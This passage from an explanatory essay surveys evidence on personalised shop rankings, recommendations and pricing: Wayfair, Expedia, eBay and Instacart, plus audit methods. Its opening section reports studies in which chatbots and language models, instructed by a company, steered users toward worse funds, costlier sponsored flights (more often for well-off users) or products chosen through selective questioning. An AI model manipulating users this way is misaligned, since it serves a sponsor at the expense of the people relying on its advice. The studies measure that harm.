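Greubel and colleagues ran an online experiment that directly tested whether a chatbot's advice can harm savers. People set up a savings plan and chose between two funds that followed the same index but charged different fees. One fund left the saver with more money whatever the market did, though the fees made this hard to see. A chatbot promoting the better fund raised the share who chose it by 23.6 percentage points, compared with people who had no advice. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share choosing the better one fell by 29.3 points. Its influence was no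 weaker when the researchers presented it as a bank's chatbot and disclosed that the bank had an interest in the choice. Human advisers who earned a commission also swayed people, but less.

AI assistants can raise spending even without being told to promote anything. For *The price of advice*, Zac and Gal gave 265 people 15 euros each to spend on an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep the change. People who used ChatGPT or Gemini spent more than those who used ordinary search, and those with a version of ChatGPT told to favour expensive items spent over a euro more. The items they bought had no better customer ratings. The assistants tended to suggest well-known brands, whereas Amazon's own search favours best-sellers. Ratings are a rough measure of quality, so some buyers may have got a better item for the extra money.

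A company may be able to steer shoppers without giving its assistant a firm order. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 language models a mild instruction to favour certain airlines, then asked them to recommend one of two flights. Eighteen of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, although it cost almost twice as much. The rates ranged from 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus to 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast. On average, the models recommended the expensive flight to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor, so the steering was personalised. The experiment didn't measure what travellers bought, and companies have since released newer models. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the test on twelve models and found that a short extra request from the user could sharply cut the rate of sponsored recommendations.

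An assistant can steer a shopper through its choice of questions, without making a false statement or biasing its ranking. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) uses simulated shoppers to study an assistant that favours a sponsor only in this way. For example, a coffee-machine assistant might ask our shopper whether she likes frothy milk, which the fancy machine makes best, but never ask how deep her shelf is. She answers truthfully, and the assistant recommends the fancy machine because it best fits her answers, even though it is too deep for her shelf.

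These experiments show what an assistant can do when someone instructs it to, but they don't show that retailers give such instructions. Fang, Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, ran randomised experiments with millions of users on a large international shopping platform and estimated that four uses of generative AI together added about $5 in value per consumer per year. That figure comes from sales, so, like Instacart's count of cart additions, it doesn't show whether shoppers were better off.

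### When would she find out?

A shop that sells people things they regret may lose them as customers. Suppose the shop earns an extra 10 now by steering our shopper to the fancy coffee machine, and her future custom is worth 100. Steering her then pays only if the chance of driving her away is less than 10%.

The shopper is unlikely to stop buying from the shop because of the fancy coffee machine, since it works well and she gains 10 from it. She could have gained 20 from the plain machine, but she won't learn that from using the fancy one. A shop risks losing repeat custom when its products turn out worse than shoppers expected, but the risk is much smaller when they are merely worse than products the shoppers never saw.

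When a product is bad, the risk to the shop depends on how soon the shopper notices. She finds out that shoes pinch the first time she walks in them, and many shops will take them back. She may never find out that a food supplement does nothing, because she can't know how she would have felt without it. A small difference in a savings fund's yearly fees can add up to a large loss over 30 years, but she may not notice because the fund still grows when the market rises. And if she pays a late fee on a card, she may blame herself rather than the card company.

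In the glossiness model, the platform deals with the same user indefinitely and cares about its future profits, yet it still pushes glossy products when gloss lasts. When gloss fades quickly, it avoids them because they would soon disappoint the user. The prospect of repeat sales therefore restrains the platform mainly when shoppers discover a product's flaws quickly. However, the user in the model has nowhere else to shop. A rival platform might make a bad reputation more costly, but Acemoglu and colleagues leave that question open.

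Other customers' reviews could warn her sooner. But reviews that people write in the first week describe a product while it is still glossy.

Even shoppers who find out that a product was sponsored may not react strongly. After the book experiment, Salvi and colleagues told the readers which books had been sponsored and again offered them a dollar instead of their book. Among readers whose assistant had tried to persuade them, the share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points, from roughly a third. Most of those who had kept it the first time kept it again. Among readers who had used the search page, the share hardly changed. Real shops would not normally give their customers such an explanation.

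A shop could also try to win customers by giving better recommendations than its rivals. In *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, Schleef (2026) offered people in an experiment a choice between two algorithms. They were willing to pay for the better one but underestimated how much they would gain from it. If shoppers behave the same way outside the laboratory, a shop will earn less from honest recommendations than those recommendations are worth to its customers.

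Shoppers might eventually learn to distrust the page. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that if users fully understood what the platform knows, they could treat any offer other than the product they already rate highest as a sign of manipulation. The platform could then no longer profit from pushing glossy products, but it also couldn't use its data to help shoppers. If our shopper slightly preferred cream B, for example, she would take an offer of cream A as a trick.

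## Do shoppers gain or lose in practice?

Wayfair, a large US online shop for furniture and home goods, tested the effect of its personalised pages by withholding them from some customers at random. The experiment, described in *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization* (Korganbekova and Zuber, 2024), ran from January 2020 to December 2021 and included 9 million customers. One group saw products ranked using their own browsing history, while the other saw bestsellers first, whatever they had looked at before.

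### Wayfair's two-year experiment

Most of the detailed results are for dining chairs. Wayfair lists more than 30,000 of them, at a median price of about $350, and the median shopper makes two visits. On a shopper's first visit, the company knew nothing about her taste in chairs, so both groups saw the same list. If a shopper in the personalised group clicked only on blue chairs and came back another day, the ranking moved blue chairs towards the top. Personalised results usually filled the first 72 places, about a page and a half. Many people in the personalised group never came back and never saw a personalised page, so the averages understate the effect on those who did.

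Personalisation changed the rankings much more than it changed shoppers' behaviour. The 50 most popular chairs, which topped the bestseller list, had a median position of 74 on the personalised pages. The two groups were about equally likely to click on a product, but the personalised group made 2.4% more purchases. Revenue was 2.1% higher and Wayfair's profit was 1.5% higher.

Korganbekova and Zuber looked at returns and repeat purchases to judge whether shoppers benefited too. They report that personalisation reduced returns by 10% and made repeat purchases 2.3% more likely, but both effects are smaller than they sound.

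The regression results imply that about 67.9% of dining-chair buyers in the personalised group bought from the same category again within a year, compared with about 67.4% in the bestseller group. This difference of half a percentage point is a 2.3% increase in the odds, meaning the number of people who bought again divided by the number who didn't. There was no clear difference a week after the first purchase, but one appeared within a month and lasted at least 500 days. Many people try one or two chairs before they buy the full set, so a repeat purchase is a reasonable sign that they liked the first ones.

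The figure for returns applies only to some purchases. Customers in the bestseller group returned about 6.1% of what they bought. Those in the personalised group returned about 5.6% of the products the software picked for them, but returned other products as often as the bestseller group did, so the reduction across all purchases must be less than 10%. Wayfair also randomised who saw personalised rankings, not who bought from them. Someone who buys a chair like the ones she clicked on last week may have firm ideas about chairs and so be less likely to return any chair.

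The personalised group was slightly less likely to use filters. They also took 3.6% fewer days to buy, though this difference could be due to chance.

Korganbekova and Zuber conclude that Wayfair's personalisation did not steer people towards high-margin products, and that the company's extra profit came from additional purchases. Buyers in the personalised group chose products that cost 0.5% more. Wayfair's profit on their purchases was 0.4% higher, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. But the ranking described in the paper used only clicks, additions to the cart and purchases, which would make b zero in the earlier scoring rule. The experiment is therefore good evidence about personalised ranking without steering, but weak evidence about what happens when a retailer does steer.

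Sellers with below-median revenue earned 20% more under personalised rankings, and their products were 15% more likely to appear on the first two pages. Korganbekova and Zuber also used software to measure how much each chair's photograph resembled the others, and found that personalisation helped moderately unusual chairs most. One explanation is that people who want a very unusual chair can find it by typing specific words, and the most ordinary chairs need little help.

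Returns and repeat purchases are better measures of a shopper's interests than clicks, but they would miss a case like the fancy coffee machine, which a customer has no reason to send back.

### A retailer that gives weight to profit

Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov (2024), in *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, studied a ranking that took profit into account. In a large randomised experiment, an online retailer replaced a bestseller list with personalised rankings. Shoppers with personalised rankings searched more and bought more. More searching can be a good sign, since relevant products give people a reason to keep looking.

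The researchers then estimated a model of how people search and used it to infer what the retailer's software was optimising for. If high-margin products consistently rank higher than their appeal to shoppers can explain, the software must be giving some weight to profit. The researchers found that it was, but they also estimated that the personalised rankings substantially increased consumer surplus.

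Both findings can be true because the comparison is with a bestseller list. As in the earlier example with basic and premium products, a personalised page that favours profitable products can still serve shoppers better than the common page they would otherwise have seen. Donnelly and colleagues suggest that a retailer may limit how much it steers shoppers to avoid losing them.

Even a little information about a shopper can help her find a better deal. *How Do Product Recommendations Help Consumers Search Products* (Wan, Kumar and Li, 2023) reports a field experiment on the website of a US retailer of clothes and home goods. The recommendations depended on the product a shopper was looking at, not on her whole history. Each extra recommended product that people viewed raised the probability of a purchase by 15% and lowered the price they paid by $1.59. Recommendations helped most where prices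 for similar products varied widely and where there were many niche products. People also browsed fewer category pages, which suggests that recommendations replaced some of their searching.

### Do profitable rankings have to hurt shoppers?

In the earlier coffee-machine example, the ranking that earned the shop the most was bad for the shopper, because the fancy machine had a higher margin and sold almost as well as the plain one. *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* (Greminger, 2021; updated March 2026) finds much less conflict between the interests of sellers and shoppers in the Expedia hotel data.

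In 51,510 searches where Expedia listed hotels in random order, cheaper hotels gained more clicks and bookings from a higher position than expensive ones did. Hotels that travellers liked better overall also tended to gain more.

Suppose Expedia takes a 10% commission. Moving a $100 hotel to the top brings 3 extra bookings per thousand searches, and moving a $150 hotel there brings 1.5. The cheaper hotel then adds $30 in commission and the more expensive one adds $22.50, so a platform maximising only revenue will put the cheaper hotel first. It would put the more expensive hotel first only if that brought the hotel more than 2 extra bookings per thousand searches.

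Greminger built three rankings, one to maximise the platform's revenue, one for bookings and one for consumer welfare. In simulations, each did better on all three measures than both a random order and Expedia's own ranking, and the differences between the three rankings were limited. A platform that wanted to help travellers could therefore aim for more bookings, which it can count, without measuring their welfare.

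Other researchers have used the same data and found more conflict between shoppers' interests and the platform's revenue. When Ursu simulated rankings by value to the traveller, revenue fell substantially in one of four destinations, fell slightly in two and rose substantially in the fourth. According to Greminger, *Online Search and Optimal Product Rankings* (Compiani, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) also finds a substantial trade-off. In that paper's model, shoppers benefit most when the platform promotes "diamonds in the rough", products that are much better than they look before a shopper clicks on them.

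The disagreement comes from an assumption about scrolling. In the other two models, a traveller knows about every hotel on the list, and a low position only makes a hotel harder to inspect. In Greminger's model, a traveller doesn't know a hotel exists until she scrolls to it, so position has a stronger effect on what she books. Greminger shows that this model better matches how bookings depend on position. It also seems closer to how people use a long list on a phone.

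The result depends on how the platform earns its money. Greminger considers only commissions and margins that are a fixed percentage of the price, and leaves out payments for sponsored places. The coffee machines don't fit that pattern, because the shop keeps 25% of the price of the plain machine and about 32% of the price of the fancy one. A retailer whose margins vary in this way has more reason to steer shoppers towards its higher-margin products. Greminger also assumes that hotels don't change their prices when the ranking changes.

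### What happens when hotels change their prices?

The Wayfair experiment can't answer this question either. Both groups shopped from the same catalogue at the same prices. If personalised rankings had led sellers to charge more, both groups would have paid the higher prices, and comparing the groups would not have revealed the increase.

*The Personalization Paradox* (Kaye, 2023) uses an imaginary Elvis-themed hotel to explain why personalisation might lead sellers to charge more. When a booking site shows the hotel to everyone, most people who see it are ordinary travellers, so the hotel charges $120 a night. When the site learns who likes Elvis and shows the hotel mainly to them, the hotel has a reason to raise its price.

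Here is a hypothetical example of how this can undo the benefit of a better match. Suppose a room costs the hotel $40 a night to provide, ordinary travellers would pay up to $120 for it, and Elvis fans would pay up to $200. Each page brings in 100 visitors, and the hotel has enough rooms for all of them.

| Page | Fans among the visitors | Price | Rooms sold | Hotel's profit | Guests' total gain |
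|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for everyone | 10 | $120 | 100 | $8,000 | $800 |
| Personalised, old price | 60 | $120 | 100 | $8,000 | $4,800 |
| Personalised, new price | 60 | $200 | 60 | $9,600 | $0 |

At the old price, the personalised page helps shoppers, because six times as many fans find the hotel and each gains $80. But once more than half the visitors are fans, the hotel makes more profit by charging $200, even though it sells fewer rooms. Its guests then gain less than they did before personalisation.

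Competition normally limits such price increases. A traveller who would be equally happy in any of five hotels will switch to save $5, but one who strongly prefers a particular hotel won't. If a site shows each hotel mainly to people who particularly like it, every hotel has fewer customers who would switch, so all of them can charge more. This differs from personalised pricing because each hotel still charges everyone the same price.

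Theoretical models predict that shoppers gain in some markets and lose in others. In the model of Besbes and colleagues, sellers take the benefit of better recommendations when products are scarce, but shoppers keep it when there are too many products. In the model in *The paradox of platform recommendations* (Pires et al., 2025), recommendations help consumers in mature mass markets, where the platform has no incentive to provide them, and harm consumers in young, niche markets, where it does. This is the reverse of the usual view that recommendations are most valuable where products are hard to find.

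### Kaye's simulation of Expedia

Kaye estimated which effect is larger using Expedia's public records of searches between November 2012 and June 2013. The site's usual ranking at the time was not personalised. Kaye modelled how travellers search and book, how a hotel's price affected its place on the list, and how hotels would set prices to maximise profit.

Kaye then trained four new rankings on the searches with a shuffled list. The first used only information about the hotels. The second added what travellers typed in, such as the length of their stay and whether they were bringing children. The third added details such as their location and the time of their search, and the fourth added their past purchases.

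The table compares each new ranking with Expedia's old one. It shows changes in consumer surplus as percentages of what travellers spent on bookings under the old ranking.

| Information in the ranking | Consumer surplus, prices fixed | Consumer surplus, hotels reprice | Hotel profit, hotels reprice | Quantity sold, hotels reprice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels only | +4.8% | −1.5% | +4.7% | −4.3% |
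| Plus search terms | +5.4% | −3.4% | +4.8% | −4.4% |
| Plus location and timing | +4.5% | −3.6% | +4.9% | −4.5% |
| Plus past purchases | +2.3% | −5.0% | +4.9% | −4.5% |

If prices stay the same, the most personalised ranking leaves travellers better off by 2.3% of their spending. When hotels can change their prices, travellers end up 5.0% worse off, hotels get 4.5% fewer bookings, and hotel profits rise by 4.9%. Total spending barely changes, so the average amount per booking must rise by about 4.7%. Travellers lose nearly twice as much as the hotels gain.

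Expedia's income hardly changes, because Kaye assumes it takes 10% of a total that stays about the same. It would therefore have little financial reason to introduce the new ranking or to protect travellers from its effects. Kaye suggests a platform could offset the price rises by giving more weight to low prices in its ranking, but has not yet tested how well this would work.

The table also shows that almost all of the increase in hotel profits and the fall in sales occurs with the ranking that uses no information about the traveller. In the simulation, any change to a more accurate ranking weakens price competition, whether or not the ranking is personalised.

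Personal data seems to matter more for travellers, whose loss grows from 1.5% to 5.0% as the rankings use more of it. But in the column with fixed prices, the ranking with the most personal data helps travellers less than the one with none, although more information should lead to better matches. Kaye suspects the cause is the model of travellers' tastes, which leaves out some of the personal details that the rankings use and so may not count the benefit of some better matches. If so, the same problem affects the results with new prices, and could account for much of the difference between 1.5% and 5.0%.

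There are other reasons to treat the figures as rough. They describe only Expedia's largest market, and the model of travellers' behaviour rests on 2,262 searches. Kaye has not yet calculated the model's margins of error, so it's hard to say how far the 2.3% gain or the 5.0% loss might be from zero. The simulation also leaves out any change in how much travellers trust the top of the list. Kaye scales the results up to Expedia's worldwide bookings in 2013, which gives a gain of about $0.9 billion with fixed prices and a loss of about $2 billion with new prices. These estimates assume that Expedia's other markets resemble its largest one.

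In the March 2025 version of his paper, Kaye still describes parts of the analysis as work in progress. His Boston University staff page, *Aaron Kaye*, lists 2026 talks about the paper but does not include it among his publications.

### Do real sellers respond to a new page?

Kaye's simulated hotels change their prices because the model assumes they maximise profit. A 2011 redesign of eBay offers evidence that real sellers also respond to changes in page design. *Consumer Price Search and Platform Design in Internet Commerce* (Dinerstein, Einav and colleagues, 2014) compared prices before and after the redesign.

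Previously, shoppers who searched eBay for an iPhone saw a single list of offers ranked by relevance, without explicit regard to price. In the new design, they first picked an exact model, then saw the sellers of that model, mostly in order of price. A box at the top of the page showed the cheapest offer from a top-rated seller. Neither design personalised the order.

Dinerstein and colleagues compared prices for the ten best-selling products in each of five categories during the six weeks or so before eBay introduced the new page and during seven weeks in August and September, after sellers had had time to adjust. The average price that buyers paid fell by 2.1% for mobile phones, 7.7% for video games, 15.7% for digital cameras and 15.9% for textbooks, but did not fall for video game consoles.

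The fall came partly from buyers choosing cheaper offers and partly from sellers cutting their posted prices, which fell by 0.9% to 17.7% in the same four categories. Buyers changed their choices almost immediately, while the July results were generally in between, which fits with sellers taking some time to respond.

This was not a randomised experiment, and electronics tend to get cheaper anyway. Dinerstein and colleagues found a similar pattern when they allowed each product's price to follow its own steady trend, but they couldn't rule out every other change that summer.

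A closer study of one video game, Halo Reach, helps explain the fall in prices. Before the redesign, the game's buyers were already very sensitive to price, and sellers' margins were only about 10%. In the researchers' model, putting cheap offers first increased competition far more than showing buyers more offers did. With cheap offers first, a shorter list could make sellers compete harder, because a seller left off the list lost most buyers.

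eBay's new page made price more important to a seller's success, and prices fell. Kaye argues that personalised rankings make price less important, so prices should rise. The eBay evidence supports the idea that sellers respond to how the page is designed, but it doesn't show whether or how much they respond to personalisation.

eBay later ran a randomised test of different search results. The design that worked best overall started with a relevance list and let buyers move on to a list ordered by price. Going straight to the price list worked well for identical products and less well for varied ones. A shopper who wants a particular game needs only the lowest price, while someone looking for a dress needs help finding one she likes. Personalisation is most useful for the dress, which is also the kind of product where a better match could weaken price competition.

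In a field experiment, a video-on-demand service randomly varied the prices of films and where on the TV screen it recommended them. Viewers reacted less to a film's price when the film was in a prominent slot.

To see why this matters, suppose a film sells as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Slot | Sales at $4 | Sales at $7 | Revenue at $4 | Revenue at $7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | 5 | $40 | $35 |
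| Prominent | 20 | 12 | $80 | $84 |

Raising the price from $4 to $7 halves sales in the ordinary slot, so $4 brings in more money. In the prominent slot, the same increase reduces sales by only 40%, so $7 brings in more. A company that controls both the screen and the prices therefore has a reason to charge more for whatever it recommends.

The example also fits Greminger's finding that cheaper products gain more sales from a better position. Moving a film to the prominent slot adds ten sales at $4 and seven at $7. A platform that holds prices fixed would have a reason to promote cheap films, while a company free to set prices might promote a film and then raise its price.

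### How do personalised prices compare?

In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, Dubé and Misra used a randomised experiment to learn how a company's customers responded to different prices. The company had been charging too little to maximise its profit, and a higher price for everyone would have raised profit by 55%. Dubé and Misra estimated that setting a personalised price for each customer would add a further 19%, and they checked their predictions with a second experiment.

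Consumer surplus was 23% lower with personalised prices than with the most profitable single price, although more than 60% of customers benefited from lower prices. Customers as a group can lose even when most of them pay less. For example, if six customers each save 1 and the other four each pay 3 more, the group is 6 worse off.

Personalised prices reduced consumer surplus by 47% compared with the company's original price. Together, the two figures imply that consumer surplus would have fallen by about 31% if the company had moved from its original price to the most profitable single price. The company's use of its existing market power would therefore have cost customers more than its use of their data.

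A newer study of taxi rides in Prague found the same pattern in a more extreme form. The study, summarised in Microeconomic Insights' *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare*, used 1.9 million ride requests from 2016 to 2018 on Liftago, a platform where drivers bid for each trip and the rider picks an offer. The researchers simulated what would happen if the platform set the prices instead.

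If everyone requesting a given trip faced the same price, consumer surplus would fall by about a third compared with the auction, and the share of requests that ended in a ride would drop from 62.6% to 47.1%. Personalising that price would reduce consumer surplus by only another 2–3%, and 62.5% of riders would be better off. Gains would almost triple for the riders most sensitive to both price and waiting time, and fall by about half for those least sensitive to both.

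These percentages can't be compared directly with Kaye's. The 23% fall is a share of consumer surplus, which is what customers were gaining, whereas Kaye's 5% is a share of what travellers were spending. The losses also fall on different people. Personalised prices usually include discounts for people who would otherwise not buy. But when a hotel raises its price because its visitors are better matched, everyone who books there pays more, including travellers with little money to spare.

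### Why the results differ

One reason is that the studies compare personalised pages with different alternatives. The experiments at Wayfair and at the retailer in Donnelly and colleagues' study compare personalised rankings with bestseller lists. Kaye compares them with a ranking that Expedia had already tuned, and Greminger also uses a random order. In Besbes and colleagues' model, personalised recommendations can look better for shoppers when compared with a public ranking than when compared with no information.

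Whether shoppers gain or lose can depend on whether sellers change their prices. Kaye and Greminger both used the Expedia data and found that better rankings help travellers when prices stay the same. In Kaye's simulation, travellers lose only when hotels change their prices.

An ordinary A/B test compares shoppers who see a personalised page with shoppers who don't, so it misses any price change that affects both groups equally. Suppose the page is worth 3 to each shopper who sees it, but leads sellers to raise prices by 4 for everybody. Shoppers with the personalised page are then 1 worse off than before, and those without it are 4 worse off. The test would correctly show that the personalised group did better by 3, and a reader might wrongly conclude that personalisation had helped. To measure the effect on prices, a platform would have to personalise the page in some cities or product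 categories and not in others, then compare what sellers charge in each.

The length of an experiment also matters, because a short one can miss both benefits to shoppers and higher prices. Korganbekova and Zuber mention an experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba that was similar to theirs but lasted only seven hours, which is long enough to count clicks but too short to find out whether people return what they bought. At Wayfair, the difference in repeat purchases was not clear until a month had passed, and at eBay sellers took weeks to adjust.

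The studies also differ in who sets the price. On Expedia, hotels set their own. At Wayfair, third-party sellers set a wholesale price, and the company's software uses it to calculate what shoppers pay. Korganbekova and Zuber's simulation of browser privacy restrictions leaves out sellers' reactions, because sellers see only their total sales and can't tell how much of their traffic comes from personalisation. But a seller that tries a higher price and loses fewer sales than it used to has reason enough to keep that price, even if it doesn't know the cause.

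Finally, researchers can usually run such experiments only if a company agrees. Zuber worked at Wayfair, and a legal agreement kept the company's margins out of the paper. One of the four researchers on the eBay study worked for eBay, and the others obtained the data under a contract. Donnelly and colleagues found that a retailer took profit into account, and that retailer had the right to review their paper before it circulated and to ask them to remove trade secrets.

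The results may still be right, and in that last case the paper reported something the retailer might have preferred to keep quiet. But the published experiments may come from companies that treat shoppers better than most, because a retailer that steers its customers heavily has little reason to let outsiders measure the effects. Kaye and Greminger didn't need permission because Expedia had released its data for a public competition, but the company chose what to release, and the searches are now more than 13 years old.

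## Can a shopper judge a page arranged for them?

To judge a page arranged for her, a shopper has to notice that the shop has personalised it, learn what information the shop used, and work out whether the arrangement leaves her better or worse off. A company can help her with the first step and part of the second. The delivery company Deliveroo, for example, tells users in its *Ranking policy* that it ranks restaurants, grocers and products differently for each of them. The ranking depends mainly on how likely the user is to buy, and her past purchases are among the main criteria.

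She still can't tell from this whether the order is good for her, because that depends on what page she would otherwise have seen and what she would have bought from it. If she buys the fancy coffee machine from the top of her page, she is 10 worse off than with a page that opened with the plain one, but 10 better off than with a page so cluttered that she would have given up. Her page looks the same whichever of those two pages she would otherwise have seen.

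### How many shoppers does it take?

Suppose she suspects that a shop shows dearer products to people with expensive phones, like her. She could compare the average price on her page with the average on a friend's, but pages differ for many other reasons, such as what each of them looked at last week. Say the average displayed price varies between shoppers with a standard deviation of 20, and the difference she suspects is 5. The number of observers needed in each group is

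n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² × σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation and δ is the difference. The two z values set how often the test may go wrong. A z₁ of 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, the usual significance level, and a z₂ of 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, which statisticians call 80% power. The answer is 2 × 2.8² × 20² / 5², or about 251.

She would therefore need 251 people with expensive phones and 251 without. With ten friends in each group, she could reliably detect only a difference of about 25. Detecting a difference of 2.5 would take about 1,000 people in each group.

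Loading the page 251 times herself would not help, because all the visits would share one person's history, and each visit could change what the software shows her next. Even with enough observers, she would learn only that the two groups see different prices on average. She would not know what her own page would have looked like with a cheaper phone, or whether the more expensive products suit her better.

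Researchers need fewer people if they reduce the variation. If everyone searches for the same thing at the same moment and the standard deviation falls from 20 to 5, about 16 observers per group are enough.

### Real shoppers and controlled accounts

*Crowd-assisted Search for Price Discrimination in E-Commerce* (2013) describes a browser extension that was an early way to gather observers. Shoppers used it to point researchers to products whose prices might differ between customers, and the extension helped the researchers collect those prices.

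Two people can see different pages for reasons unrelated to who they are, such as an item selling out or the shop's servers being out of sync. To account for this, Hannak, Soeller and colleagues compared real shoppers with automated ones in *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites* (2014). They recruited 300 people to run searches on 16 US shopping and travel sites. Whenever one of them searched, the researchers' server sent the same search from two browsers with no history. Any difference between those two browsers' results was noise. If the real shopper's results differed from theirs by more than that, the site was probably responding to something about the shopper.

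By this test, four general retailers and five travel sites personalised their results or prices. Some prices differed by hundreds of dollars. But the researchers couldn't explain why particular people got different results, because the volunteers differed in too many ways.

To find what changed the results or prices shoppers saw, researchers set up accounts that were identical except for one feature, such as the browser or the history of clicks. Every night for a week, they used some accounts to click on or reserve cheap hotels and others to do the same with expensive ones. Priceline then listed hotels in a different order for the accounts that had chosen cheap ones, though the new order had no clear relation to price. Home Depot showed people on phones a more expensive selection than people on computers. Cheaptickets took an average of $12 off about 5% of hotels for logged-in users.

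Hannak and colleagues found that two identical accounts never got matching results on Expedia. They worked out that the site was assigning visitors at random to one of three groups and using a cookie to keep them in the same group. Two of the groups saw more expensive hotels near the top. The researchers count this as personalisation, but it was an A/B test, and the results didn't depend on anything about the visitor. Two friends comparing screens could have seen the same difference every day for nearly three weeks and wrongly concluded that Expedia had profiled them.

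This method can detect only the influences that researchers think to vary, so it can't show that a site does not personalise. Purchase histories are also expensive to create. The team could reserve hotel rooms and cancel them, but at an ordinary shop they would have had to buy goods and send them back.

### The Instacart price tests

Prices are easier to check than rankings. The same box of cereal from the same shop at the same moment would normally have one price, so two screenshots are enough to show a difference.

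*Same Cart Different Price* (2025) reports an investigation of this kind by Groundwork Collaborative, a US think tank, working with Consumer Reports and the media organisation More Perfect Union. In five tests in September 2025, covering three Safeway and two Target stores, volunteers added the same 18 to 20 items to their Instacart baskets at the same time. Most joined by video call, and they sent in screenshots without buying anything. Of the 437 participants, 193 provided records complete enough to analyse.

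About 74% of the items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. At one Safeway in Washington, D.C., a dozen eggs had five prices, from $3.99 to $4.79. Nearly all the volunteers fell into groups whose members saw the same price as each other for every item in the basket.

Basket totals varied by about 7% on average, which Groundwork Collaborative says could amount to $1,200 a year for a household of four. Based on the published totals, this 7% appears to be roughly the gap between the most expensive and cheapest baskets at a store. A household would therefore pay the extra $1,200 only if it were always in the most expensive group instead of the cheapest. If Instacart kept reassigning people at random, a household's higher and lower totals would mostly cancel out.

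Some differences affected only how good an offer looked. Everyone at one Seattle store could buy a box of crackers for $3.99, but the crossed-out "original" price was $5.93 for some people and $6.69 for others. The same offer therefore looked like a 33% or 40% discount.

The investigators found no meaningful link between the prices and the volunteers' age, race, gender, income or, for the Target tests, past use of Instacart. This fits the company's account that it assigned customers to price groups at random, by location and product category, without using personal data. But it doesn't prove that account, since 193 people across five stores are too few to reveal a small effect, and a seller might use clicks or purchases that the investigators couldn't see.

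*Same Cart Different Price*, a presentation to a United Nations working group (Gardner and Gedye, 2026), pointed out that patents held by Instacart and its pricing subsidiary Eversight mention purchase history, age and income. Instacart replied that the patents use broad language to keep its options open. Patents show what a company has considered doing, which may not be what it did. If shoppers were grouped at random, the price differences came from A/B tests and not personalised pricing.

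Gardner and Gedye also dispute Instacart's statement that most customers saw the standard price, because 92% of shoppers in one test saw a basket total above the lowest. Both claims can be true. At the Seattle Safeway, 62% of volunteers saw Wheat Thins crackers at $4.89, the highest of four prices. If $4.89 was the standard price, the test gave the other 38% a discount and overcharged nobody. If the crackers would have cost $4.31 without the test, the test raised the price for 84% of the volunteers. By pooling their screenshots, the volunteers learned what prices others saw, but not what price they would all have seen without the test.

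A shopper on her own would have been unlikely to notice any of this. Instacart had assured retailers on its website that "End shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment." Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025) describes the program's purpose as helping retailers learn what customers would pay.

On 22 December 2025, about two weeks after the findings appeared, Instacart announced it was ending all item price tests. It said two families buying the same items from the same store at the same time would now see the same prices, and repeated that the tests had never used personal data. Retailers can still set different prices for different stores.

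Instacart still allows retailers and food brands to test discounts on its customers, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. Instacart had told the investigators that brands may use data on shoppers' behaviour to set discounts, so two families may still pay different amounts. In January 2026, New York's attorney general complained that Instacart had put its notice about algorithmic pricing on a page shoppers could reach only through fine print.

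### Can outsiders measure a ranking?

A ranking has no single number that should be the same for everyone. Hannak and colleagues used three measures to compare two pages. The Jaccard index is the number of products that appear on both pages divided by the number that appear on at least one. Kendall's τ compares the order of every pair of products, and runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. The third measure shows how close the expensive products are to the top:

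price score = p₁ + p₂ / log₂2 + p₃ / log₂3 + …

Here p₁ is the price of the product listed first, p₂ the price of the second, and so on. The researchers divided this score by the score the page would have if its products were sorted from most to least expensive, so the highest possible value is 1.

These measures can miss the kind of steering that matters to our shopper. Of her three coffee machines, the plain one costs 80, the fancy one 95 and the unfamiliar one 100. In the earlier scoring example, they were first ranked plain, unfamiliar, fancy. Giving weight to the shop's margin moved the fancy machine from last to first.

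| Measure | Result of the change |
|---|---|
| Jaccard index between the two pages | 1 (same products) |
| Kendall's τ between the two pages | −0.33 (very different order) |
| Price score | falls from 0.98 to 0.97 |

The change benefited the shop at the shopper's expense. However, outsiders can see prices but not margins, so an auditor would conclude that the new page puts slightly cheaper products near the top. The price score doesn't show the harm because the shop is promoting high-margin products, and the fancy machine isn't the most expensive of the three.

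Much of the recent work on personalised rankings studies social media instead of shops. In *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), researchers trained accounts by searching for and watching partisan channels. After checking from the recommended videos that TikTok had picked up each account's political leaning, they recorded the comments under a set of test videos. Accounts with different leanings saw largely the same comments, but in different orders. A shop could reorder search results in the same way, and an audit that checked only which products appeared would find almost no difference between shoppers.

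Simple artificial accounts follow a script, so they behave less like real people. They also make it hard to separate a platform's response to a user's profile from its response to her behaviour. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, had a language model operate each account according to a detailed description of a person. Several accounts shared the same description but showed the platform a different age, gender or location. The effect of changing the profile is then

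Δ = E[Y | profile 1, behaviour π] − E[Y | profile 0, behaviour π]

where Y is some property of the content shown, such as the share that is political, E means the average, and π is the fixed way in which the model responds to what it sees.

The researchers ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days from the 2024 US election, using 14 such descriptions. Changing the profile mostly had no detectable effect on average across all accounts. Within groups of accounts that shared a description, significant effects were about twice as common as expected by chance, and they went in both directions. The same problem could arise in a shop. If software steers half its visitors to more expensive products and half to cheaper ones by the same amount, the average difference is zero no matter how many observers take part.

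X also has a feed that shows posts from the accounts a user follows in chronological order, so Morosini and colleagues could compare the personalised feed with it. A shop's bestseller list could serve the same purpose, although it is only one of many pages the shop might otherwise have shown.

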